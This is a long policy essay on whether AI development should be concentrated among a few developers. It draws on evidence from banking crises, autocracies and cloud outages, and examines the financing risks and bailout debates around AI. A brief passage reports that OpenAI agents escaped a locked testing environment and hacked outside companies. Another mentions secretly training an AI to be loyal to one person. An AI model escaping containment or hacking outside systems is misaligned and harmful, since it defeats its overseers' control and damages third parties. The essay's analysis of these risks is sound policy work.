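Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous step, a majority will approve it about 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% for a single developer deciding alone. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to stop developers from acting alone, but a poor reason to have only one developer. Requiring unanimity would block too many good steps. If each of the five has an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good step, all five will approve it only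 17% of the time.

A vote among developers would also have a biased electorate. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who thought an initiative was dangerous may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Researchers who refuse to build frontier models because they think it's dangerous wouldn't get a vote, and neither would the public.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without permission mostly do good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this objection, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness did them good. Both replies are speculative, but a good average record does little to show that acting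 without permission is safe if one failure could be far worse than all the earlier ones.

### Slowing down together

Another argument is that a few large companies are easier to inspect and to bring to an agreement. If each company has an independent 5% chance of breaking a promise to slow down, the chance that all of them will keep it is 77% with five companies and 36% with twenty.

In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI could soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to control it. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma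 because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows down alone loses ground.

The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi says he thinks this distinction allowed so many people to sign. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter played down the danger. By one count Zvi cites, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, though they included several chief scientists.

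Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from doing that sort of thing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help. By November he wanted legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what it would contain:

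- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to develop its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.
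- The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

Amodei opposes a full pause. Anthropic already makes its own models wait 14 days, and has postponed training its next one from November to January. In the race model, a compulsory wait stops any developer from getting ahead by skipping it.

Having few AI developers makes it possible to inspect them all, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. In July, when there were only a handful of frontier developers, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Amodei says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

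David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of the many small custom models that businesses use can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take about 0.1% of sales at a company with annual revenue of $47 billion, as Anthropic had in May. It would take all the sales of a start-up with revenue of $50 million, which would have to close.

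Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so a carefully drafted law could exempt nearly all small models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting these models would leave that danger in place, while covering them would impose the cost Sacks describes.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that the company asking everyone to slow down is the one winning the race. A leader with an insecure lead has the most to gain from keeping newcomers out, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of rulers who block new technology. That is a reason to check whether the rules would bind the leader too. Testing costs would fall hardest on newcomers, whereas a required wait before using a much stronger model to help build the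 next one would most restrict whoever has the strongest model.

Karpf also doubted that embedded evaluators would achieve much. In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a precedent, have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He was criticising the September plan. The November plan includes a power to block training and releases, which would largely address his objection, but Congress hasn't enacted it.

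An American law wouldn't bind China either. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't. In response, Amodei would combine regulation with tighter controls on China's access to chips and data centres. That might preserve the American lead long enough for developers to use it for safety work. But Chinese developers already publish the weights of models not far behind the best American ones, so a few American companies may control too little of the frontier for this argument to hold.

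### Who gets to find the mistakes

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, thinks that limiting AI development to a few companies makes it less safe. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he argued that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many capable people could openly challenge assumptions and find errors. He accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But he thinks that if the dangers are so large, more researchers should be studying them, yet researchers increasingly need a private company's permission to do so.

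Konwinski's example is a policy under which Anthropic could quietly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. His concern is that the company thought the decision was its to make.

The arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse also supports having many groups look for flaws. If each research group has an independent 10% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in time, the chance that at least one finds it is 41% with five groups and 99.5% with fifty. But these groups don't need the ability to release a model in order to study it. A developer could give them deep access on its own servers without publishing the weights, which would add most of the extra scrutiny but few of the extra groups that might release a dangerous model because they underestimate the risk. However, the developer could withdraw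 access from anyone who embarrassed it, so someone else would have to guarantee the right to inspect.

Beyond inspection, Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, with enough computing power to work at the frontier. This would give researchers independence, but if the commons trained and published frontier models, it would also become another competing developer.

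CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios by a European think tank, illustrates the risks of both open and concentrated AI. In one scenario, a company publishes a capable model with safeguards against misuse, outsiders remove them within months, and a wave of automated hacking follows that nobody can stop. In another, the United States restricts open models after a series of deepfake crises, and a few firms become so dominant that even governments may be unable to challenge them. These scenarios are fictional and don't show how likely either outcome is.

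### One Western project or several

The argument for having few AI developers, taken to its logical end, favours having only one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines that option for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but is very unsure.

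A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove the companies' reason to scrutinise each other's systems. Pooling the West's chips might give it a longer lead over China and so more time to be careful, but it might also prompt China to pool its own chips or blockade Taiwan. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment.

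The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks it would be harder to steal from, which would keep out criminals and small states, but China might respond by trying harder.

Forethought's greatest worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rivals with the expertise to notice if someone had secretly trained its AI to be loyal to that person. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and would probably be closely tied to one government and one president. Its designers could add checks and balances, or let other companies sell access to its models. But a monopoly could drop these commitments once it was powerful enough, whereas competition forces companies to offer good products.

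Whether a merger is worth it depends heavily on how likely one thinks each disaster is. Suppose a merger cuts the risk of AI escaping human control by a fifth but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, the merger lowers it by two percentage points while adding three points of dictatorship risk, so it does more harm than good. If the risk starts at 50%, the merger lowers it by ten points and is clearly worth it. Forethought puts the risk of losing control below 10%, but many supporters of a single project would put it much higher.

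### Which dangers fall and which rise

Having fewer AI developers reduces the pressure to race and the chance that one optimistic developer takes a dangerous step alone. It probably also makes it harder for dangerous models to spread. But flaws are more likely to go unnoticed, a single bad decision affects more people, and the remaining developers become harder to challenge.

Law can reduce the dangers of having many AI developers without reducing their number, by making all of them wait and letting none release a frontier model on its own judgement. It is much harder to write laws that do the job of independent rivals, particularly if the government is part of the problem. That favours several developers under common rules over either a single project or many unregulated developers, but only if governments can enforce the rules. If they can't, each additional developer is another chance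 for something to go wrong, and the case for having very few becomes much stronger.

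## Whether concentrated systems have failed more often or more severely

Much of the argument about concentration and fragility rests on simple models, but banks, governments and computer systems have failed often enough to test parts of it. A fair test must separate how often a system fails from how much harm each failure does. Suppose a country with a few large banks has a crisis every 40 years that costs 20% of a year's output, and a country with many small banks has one every 20 years that costs 8%. The first country has half as many crises but loses more on average, 0.5% of output a year compared with 0.4%. If harm grows with the square of the loss, the first country's crises do about three times as much harm in the long run.

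### Banking crises

In theory, concentration could make banks either safer or riskier. A bank with few competitors earns higher profits, which absorb losses and give its owners more to lose if it fails. But *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) showed that such a bank can also charge more for loans, and higher interest rates lead borrowers to take more risk, which can make the bank itself riskier.

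Suppose a firm borrows $100 from a bank and can choose between a safe project that pays $120 and a gamble with an even chance of paying $130 or nothing. If the gamble fails, the firm repays nothing. At 5% interest, the safe project leaves the firm with $15 and the gamble leaves it with $12.50 on average. At 15% interest, the safe project leaves $5 and the gamble leaves $7.50 on average, so the firm gambles and the bank has an even chance of losing its money.

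*Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2007) found that banking crises were less likely in countries with more concentrated banking systems, after allowing for growth, inflation, interest rates and other conditions. The study covered 69 countries that had 47 banking crises between 1980 and 1997, and it measured concentration as the share of bank assets held by the three largest banks. No version of the test showed a significant link between higher concentration and more crises.

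A raw count of the countries in their data, without any of those allowances, gives a rough picture.

| Share of bank assets at the three largest banks | Countries | Countries that had a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 17 | 13 (76%) |
| 50% to 89% | 35 | 18 (51%) |
| 90% or more | 17 | 10 (59%) |

Crises were most common where banking was least concentrated, but the most concentrated systems did no better than those in the middle. The United States, Japan, Italy and India are all in the least concentrated group, and all had crises. They also have large economies, and when Beck and colleagues allowed for the size of each economy, the link between concentration and crises disappeared. The pattern may therefore have more to do with the kind of country than with concentration.

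Beck and colleagues suspect that concentrated banking systems have fewer crises because their banks are larger and spread their loans more widely. The link between concentration and fewer crises weakened when they allowed for average bank size, which fits that explanation. They found little support for the idea that a few banks are easier to supervise than many, an argument people also make for having few AI developers. Countries with lower barriers to new banks also had fewer crises, although the data on barriers come from a 1999 survey, conducted after the crises had begun.

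The study also counts every crisis equally, whether the rescue costs 2% of GDP or 30%.

Studies of individual banks reach a different conclusion. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, thought the evidence was mixed partly because most researchers had measured either risk or competition well, but not both. They examined about 2,500 American banks and a similar number from 134 non-industrialised countries. To estimate how close each bank was to failure, they added its average profit to its capital, both as a share of assets, and divided the total by the typical swing in its profit. A bank with an average profit of 1%, capital of 9% and a typical swing of 2 percentage points scores 5, which means its profit would have to fall by five times the typical swing to wipe out its capital.

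Boyd and colleagues found that banks in more competitive markets were safer, with no trade-off between competition and stability. But the score used to measure safety captures ordinary fluctuations better than rare disasters, and banks that look safe individually can still collapse together if they all hold the same kind of loan.

The best evidence on severity covers a much longer period. *Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2023) uses the annual balance sheets of more than 11,000 banks since 1870 to compare the five largest banks in each of 17 advanced economies with the rest. The largest banks tended to take more risk before a crisis. During the crisis, they lost more of their shareholders' money and cut lending more. Yet they failed less often than small banks and usually came out with a larger market share.

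This comparison is between banks in the same country, so it can't show whether a country would be better off with smaller ones. But the largest banks lost more in crises, which undermines one defence of their size, that they survived because they were better run.

### Canada and the United States in the Depression

People who think a few large banks are safer often cite the Great Depression. The United States had about 25,000 banks in 1929, most with a single office, and around 9,000 failed between 1930 and 1933. Canada had about ten banks with thousands of branches between them, and none failed.

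The most likely explanation for the difference is that Canadian banks could open branches anywhere in the country, while American law confined most banks to one state and many to one town. When crop prices collapsed, a bank in an American farming town lost money on most of its loans at once, whereas a Canadian bank could cover its losses on the prairies with income from Toronto and Montreal. Deposit insurance can't explain the difference, because the American federal scheme began only in 1934 and the Canadian one in 1967. A central bank can't explain it either, since Canada didn't have one until 1935.

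So thousands of separately run American banks had made the same bet on farming. Diversification and concentration tend to come together in banking, because a bank that lends all over a country is usually large. If American law had allowed banks to open branches nationwide, the country would probably have had fewer and safer banks.

Canada's banks may also have had government help. They could borrow from the finance ministry, and the government had strong reasons not to let any of them collapse. The economists Lawrence Kryzanowski and Gordon Roberts argued in 1993 that most of the big Canadian banks would have been insolvent during the 1930s if they had valued their assets at market prices, and that an unspoken government guarantee kept depositors calm. Other economists dispute the calculation. If it is right, having ten banks helped partly because a government could guarantee all of them,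 which would have been much harder with 25,000.

Canada still had a severe depression, in which output fell roughly as much as it did in the United States. Because none of Canada's large banks failed, the comparison doesn't show how much damage such a failure would have done.

The contrast between Canada and the United States continued in the 1980s and 1990s. In Beck and colleagues' data, the three largest banks held 58% of bank assets in Canada and 19% in the United States. They count no crisis in Canada between 1980 and 1997 and one in the United States from 1980 to 1992, though they accept that many people would dispute the US dates.

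### Governments and their leaders

*Democracy and the variability of economic performance* (Almeida and Ferreira, 2002) tested Sah's prediction that centralised countries would have more volatile economies by comparing growth rates in autocracies and democracies. Growth varied more in autocracies, both between countries and within them, and the best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. According to Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the variance was 4.5 times as large in autocracies, so growth was typically about twice as far from its average. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) found the same pattern in 184 countries, with some data going back to 1789.

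It is well established that autocracies have more volatile growth, but the reason is not. Autocracies are more likely to be poor, to depend on exports of raw materials and to fight wars, and any of these could make growth unstable. When *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) controlled for such factors, autocracy no longer reliably predicted volatile growth. The paper also found that growth varied far more during each leader's time in office than between leaders, which weakens the case that good and bad leaders are the main cause of the volatility.

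Some researchers have tried to get around this by looking for historical differences that shaped a country's politics but shouldn't otherwise affect its economy. In *Electing for stability*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) used exposure to the medieval Church, whose marriage rules may have weakened clans and helped representative government develop. With this method, they found that democracy made growth steadier in every decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. In their simpler estimates for 98 to 151 countries, democracy reduced the typical yearly swing in growth by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

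But *Institutions and economic volatility* (Ponczek and Mattos, 2009) used the death rates of early European settlers in a similar way and found that the more centralised former colonies were no more volatile than the democratic ones. Neither result is conclusive, because medieval marriage rules and settlers' diseases could both have affected today's economies through something other than politics.

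Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided much of this problem by studying leaders who died in office, either naturally or in accidents. Comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of leader is misleading, because a boom can keep a leader in power and a slump can bring one down. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy. Among leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, Jones and Olken found 57 such deaths with enough data to study. They excluded assassinations, which economic trouble might provoke. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and after.

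Growth changes from one five-year period to the next anyway, so they needed to know whether it changes more when a leader dies. Suppose a country's yearly growth typically varies by σ percentage points, and a leader one standard deviation better than average adds θ points a year. If successive leaders are no more alike than any other two, the variance of the change between the two periods is

2σ²/5 + 2θ²

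In these countries σ was about 6, so the first term is 14.4. The variance around the deaths was 31% higher than that, or 4.5 more, so θ is about 1.5 points.

Jones and Olken estimated that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. They couldn't detect any effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was clearest for those who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Ten years under such a better-than-average autocrat would leave a country about 50% richer than ten years under one equally far below average. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after his death, although no single case can prove that leaders have this effect.

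Two checks support the claim that the leaders caused the changes. Growth didn't predict when leaders would die, and when Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, the effect vanished. Almeida and Ferreira's comparison can't provide similar evidence of causation, because countries don't become autocracies at random. For the same reason, Jones and Olken's evidence that individual leaders matter is stronger than their evidence that autocracy makes them matter. Dividing the 57 deaths into smaller groups also leaves few deaths in each.

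On average, growth hardly changed after the leaders' deaths, so some countries lost a good leader and others lost a bad one. Choosing good leaders could therefore make concentrated power less risky, but it is difficult to tell which leaders are good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. When growth swings by 6 percentage points from year to year, luck alone typically moves a five-year average by 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between an average autocrat and a good one. A leader's record is too short to show skill, as is the record of an investor who makes a few very large bets.

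Sah's argument is about variance, but concentrated power may also lower average growth. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared democracies with institutionalised autocracies, where parties or other institutions share power, and personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds it. Across 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Over fifty years, a gap of one percentage point a year compounds to 64% more income.

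Blattman and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for economic trouble before a change of regime. They link it to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict, and suggest that rulers who decide alone may hear only what their subordinates think they want to hear. They are careful about claiming cause and effect. Knutsen likewise found that single-party regimes grew faster than personalist ones, but he was surprised to find no benefit from stronger legislative checks on the autocrat, so it is unclear which kind of constraint accounts for the faster growth.

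### Software and cloud outages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update referred to a 21st piece of data when the software supplied only 20, and the error crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million went down. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

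CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the affected computers couldn't start normally. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and it took about ten days to get nearly all of them running again. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled around 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

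The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began in northern Virginia, where Amazon has one of its main groups of data centres. Two automated programs that maintained the internet address of a database service conflicted and left the address blank. Amazon fixed the address in about three hours, but many of its other services relied on that database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, the messaging app Signal and some British banks. Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, logged about 17 million complaints from 60 countries.

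The risk-modelling company CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million from the Amazon outage, compared with $400 million to $1.5 billion from CrowdStrike's. Uninsured losses were probably much larger in both cases. Amazon is by far the bigger company, so market share is a poor guide to how much damage a supplier can do. The damage can depend more on how deeply the supplier's product is built into other systems and how hard the product is to repair.

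CrowdStrike has several competitors, and customers could have protected themselves in advance. Once the failures began, it was too late for most of them to switch, because a computer that won't start can't install a competing product. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main software, but not the kind of data update that caused the crash. The company has since let them delay those updates too.

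Amazon's customers could have kept a working copy of their service in another region or with another cloud company, and some did. But a backup costs money every month, while outages that require it are rare. It also works only if few customers need their backups at once. Amazon has 26% of the cloud market, so if all its customers tried to move to other providers in an emergency, those providers would need roughly 35% more capacity.

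Neither case shows that concentrated computing fails more often. Suppose 1,000 companies run their own servers, and each is down for 20 hours a year at random times. At any given moment two or three of them are down, and their customers can go elsewhere, as a traveller can rebook when one airline's computers crash. If all 1,000 move to a single cloud provider that is down for 15 hours a year, each company has less downtime than before, but they all go down together and their customers can't switch to another.

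Figures comparing failures at shared suppliers with failures at firms that run their own systems are hard to find. People remember the CrowdStrike and Amazon outages because they were so large, while few outsiders notice when one firm's own server breaks down. The two outages are good evidence that a small error at a widely used supplier can do billions of dollars of damage, but they don't show whether companies would be better off without such suppliers.

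### How much of this applies to AI

The evidence that favours concentration is the least likely to apply to AI. Large banks were probably safer because they lent to many places and industries that got into trouble at different times. A large AI developer sells much the same model to all its customers, so when it grows, more people depend on the same model. It could diversify by building several very different models, but that would be expensive, and the measured overlap between existing models' errors suggests it might not help much.

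Banks also suffer from runs, in which depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Deposit insurance exists largely to prevent this. An AI model doesn't get worse when its users leave, so a developer can't suffer a run in quite that way. But a developer that loses its investors' confidence may be unable to pay for the computing it has promised to buy, and no insurance scheme would replace the investors' money. The largest banks took more risk and came out of crises more dominant. Their record would be most relevant to AI companies if those companies came to expect rescues like those that large banks received in 2008.

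A founder with most of the votes resembles an autocrat without a legislature because nobody inside the organisation can overrule either one. But a state has an army, police and the power to tax, and its citizens can't easily leave. An AI company's staff can resign, its customers can buy from a rival and a court can order it to stop. One person's mistakes should therefore do less damage at a company than in a dictatorship, as long as those checks remain. The checks would weaken if one developer got so far ahead that its staff and customers had nowhere comparable to go. Jones and Olken's 2.1 points measure growth under national leaders, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for chief executives.

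The outages are the closest match to AI, because AI companies also deliver software over the internet. A developer that updates a popular model can change how it behaves for millions of people on the same day, as CrowdStrike did with its software. The developer can limit the damage from a faulty update by trying it on a small share of users first. Switching AI models may also be easier for customers than moving a whole business to another cloud, because many programs can send the same request to several developers' models.

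CrowdStrike's mistake was obvious within minutes because screens went blue, and the company knew which file to withdraw. The main difference is that a flaw in a popular AI model could go unnoticed for months, as Shelby fears with banks' lending models. If the flaw made the model write slightly insecure code, that code would still be in customers' products after the developer fixed the model.

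## Whether AI investors and executives would bear the losses of a failed bet

The largest banks took more risk before crises, perhaps partly because their lenders expected a government to repay them if the bank couldn't. If lenders to AI companies expect the same, those companies can borrow cheaply for bets that aren't worth making.

### How a guarantee changes a decision

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. The owner puts in $20 million and borrows the other $80 million. The data centre has a 30% chance of returning $250 million and a 70% chance of returning $20 million. On average it returns $89 million and so loses $11 million.

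Ignoring interest, lenders who expect no help from the government will ask to be promised $220 million. They would receive $220 million 30% of the time and $20 million the rest of the time, which averages $80 million. The owner would keep only $30 million from a success, worth $9 million on average, and wouldn't risk $20 million for that, so nobody would build the data centre.

If the government guarantees the debt, lenders need a promise of only $80 million in repayment. The owner now keeps $170 million if the bet succeeds, which is worth $51 million on average, so the owner goes ahead. If the bet fails, taxpayers owe the lenders the missing $60 million.

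| | No guarantee | Guaranteed debt |
|---|---|---|
| Amount promised to lenders | $220m | $80m |
| Owner's profit if the project succeeds | $10m | $150m |
| Owner's loss if it fails | $20m | $20m |
| Owner's average result | −$11m | +$31m |
| Taxpayers' average result | 0 | −$42m |

If the company fails, the owner loses the whole $20 million either way. A government can therefore let a failed company's shareholders lose everything and still have encouraged the gamble, because the encouragement came from the cheap loan. To remove that encouragement, the government would have to let lenders lose money too.

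Even an unwritten and uncertain guarantee can be enough for the owner to break even. In this example, that happens when lenders think there is a 26% chance that the government will repay their $80 million. Requiring owners to risk more of their own money makes such a bet less attractive. An owner who had to put in $65 million would lose money on average even if the government guaranteed the other $35 million.

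### What lenders and executives got in 2008

The American rescues of 2008 began with the investment bank Bear Stearns and spread to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the insurer AIG and then Wall Street as a whole. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* describes the terms as extremely favourable to the companies. The economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated that the government's plan of October 2008 raised the value of the largest banks' shares and debt by about $130 billion, and that nearly all of the gain went to the debt holders.

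Banks that lenders expect to be rescued can also borrow more cheaply in ordinary years. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that this advantage had been worth up to $70 billion to the largest American banks in 2011–12, and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. These estimates are rough, since large banks might borrow cheaply for other reasons. The US Government Accountability Office found in the same year that the American banks' advantage had been large during the crisis but had since shrunk or reversed, perhaps because new rules had made lenders less confident of a rescue.

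Bank executives lost a great deal on paper in the 2008 financial crisis but mostly stayed rich. James Cayne, who had run Bear Stearns, sold his shares that year for $61 million, down from about $1 billion a year earlier. But Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that, from 2000 on, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both groups came out well ahead over the whole period, although Lehman went bankrupt and Bear Stearns survived only through a subsidised takeover.

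Having a lot to lose didn't obviously make bank executives careful either. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the financial crisis, and possibly did worse. This counts against the argument that owners with large stakes decide well. The executives may have sincerely believed in their bets, in which case making them bear the losses would punish them for the mistake but not prevent it.

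In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares to investors. They would keep that money even if the company later failed.

### The "backstop" remark

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" to help finance data-centre chips. She meant a guarantee on the debt, as shown in the right-hand column of the table. She quickly withdrew the remark and said she had worded it clumsily (Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*).

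Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). He added that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also ruled out a bailout. He said the country had at least five major developers: "If one fails, others will take its place". A day later, officials told reporters that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

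Senator Elizabeth Warren wasn't reassured, and in January 2026 she wrote to Altman to ask when OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout. Her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026) gives her reasons. OpenAI had committed to spending nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years and had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. In March 2025 it had asked the White House to support tax credits and loans for companies that build AI infrastructure, and in October it asked for a wider tax credit.

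Warren's letter groups forms of help that affect risk differently. A tax credit for building a data centre costs the government the same whether the data centre succeeds or fails. A loan guarantee appears to cost nothing until the borrower fails, so it is politically easy to give. It is also worth most to the riskiest borrowers. Warren objects to taxpayers carrying the risk while executives and investors keep the gains, but she doesn't oppose either form of help in principle.

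Some Democrats wanted Congress to rule out a rescue in advance. On 29 October 2026, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution with 11 colleagues, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse* (Casar, 2026). It opposes emergency loans, capital injections and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms that got into trouble by investing in AI. Failed companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and executives who took excessive risks or broke the law would have to return their gains and pay penalties.

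Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, made a similar case in *No AI company is too big to fail*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 19 November. He warned that AI investment had become a risk to the whole economy and said Congress should rule out a taxpayer-funded rescue. He planned to introduce his own resolution when Congress returned, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

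### Who would lose money

Investors have already taken large losses on AI without a rescue. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, reports that the hedge fund Situational Awareness was up 439% for the year before its portfolio fell 67% in July. By those figures, someone who invested in January would still have been up about 78%, but someone who invested at the end of June would have lost two thirds of their money.

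A wider fall in share prices would hurt people who never chose to bet on AI. Casar's resolution puts the combined value of ten or fewer large AI-related companies at more than $27 trillion, so a 30% fall would cost their shareholders about $8 trillion. Many of those shareholders are ordinary savers whose pension funds track the whole market. Governments don't normally compensate people for falling share prices, and they didn't after the technology crash of 2000. They are much more likely to step in when lenders can't get their money back, because a lender that fails can bring down others.

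For most of the boom, the biggest companies could pay for data centres out of profits, which limited this danger. But their spending has grown very fast. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned about $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026).

In November, the Federal Reserve reported that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 as of October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Publicly traded debt of this kind totaled more than $1.1 trillion, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. Private loans make the overall total hard to measure. If the expectation of a rescue lowered the interest rate on that $1.1 trillion by half a percentage point, borrowers would save $5.5 billion a year.

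Seven technology companies had just over $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets in mid-2026, plus another $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees that don't count as debt (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). For example, a company that signs a 15-year lease on an unfinished data centre has promised to pay the rent, but it doesn't record the lease as debt until the building is ready to use. Some of these promises pay for services the companies will need anyway, so the $3 trillion isn't a forecast of losses.

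Special-purpose companies, which exist only to own a particular project, make borrowing even harder to see. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl set one up to build a data centre in Louisiana, with about $27 billion of debt. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the site and can leave after a few years. If it leaves and the site is worth too little, Meta has promised to compensate investors up to a limit, and the investors would bear losses beyond that.

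Chip designers also finance their own customers, an arrangement known as circular financing. Suppose a designer invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the designer's chips. The designer reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the developer. If the developer fails, the designer loses both its investment and future sales to that developer.

Some chip makers go further and guarantee their chips' future value. Suppose a small cloud company borrows against chips that cost $10 billion, and the maker promises that they will still fetch $4 billion in three years. If they fetch $1 billion, the maker owes $3 billion. The most likely cause of such a low price is a collapse in demand for new chips, so the maker would probably have to pay when its own sales had fallen. According to 樊, the Fed concluded that such arrangements could expose these companies to a downturn far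 more than their reported debts suggest.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This includes loans to very safe borrowers, such as large technology companies and electricity utilities, as well as to data-centre developers and private credit funds (which lend directly to companies). A 10% loss would be about $100 billion, less than the six largest American banks together earn in a year. The Fed considers the banking system sound, and losses on AI alone would probably have to be extreme to threaten it. They would be more dangerous if they coincided with other losses, such as on shares or property.

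Taxpayers could also bear part of an AI loss through life insurers, without any politician voting for a bailout. Dayen points out that many private equity firms own both a private credit business, which makes AI loans, and a life insurer, which can buy them. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, usually up to a limit. The funds collect the money from surviving insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct these payments from their taxes over several years. Lucas (2026) reports in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that American insurance regulators have begun to examine whether the credit ratings on insurers' data-centre investments are reliable.

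Pension funds are exposed too, through bonds and private credit funds as well as shares. Workers bear the loss if their pensions depend on investment returns. If a city has promised its staff a fixed pension, its taxpayers have to make up the shortfall.

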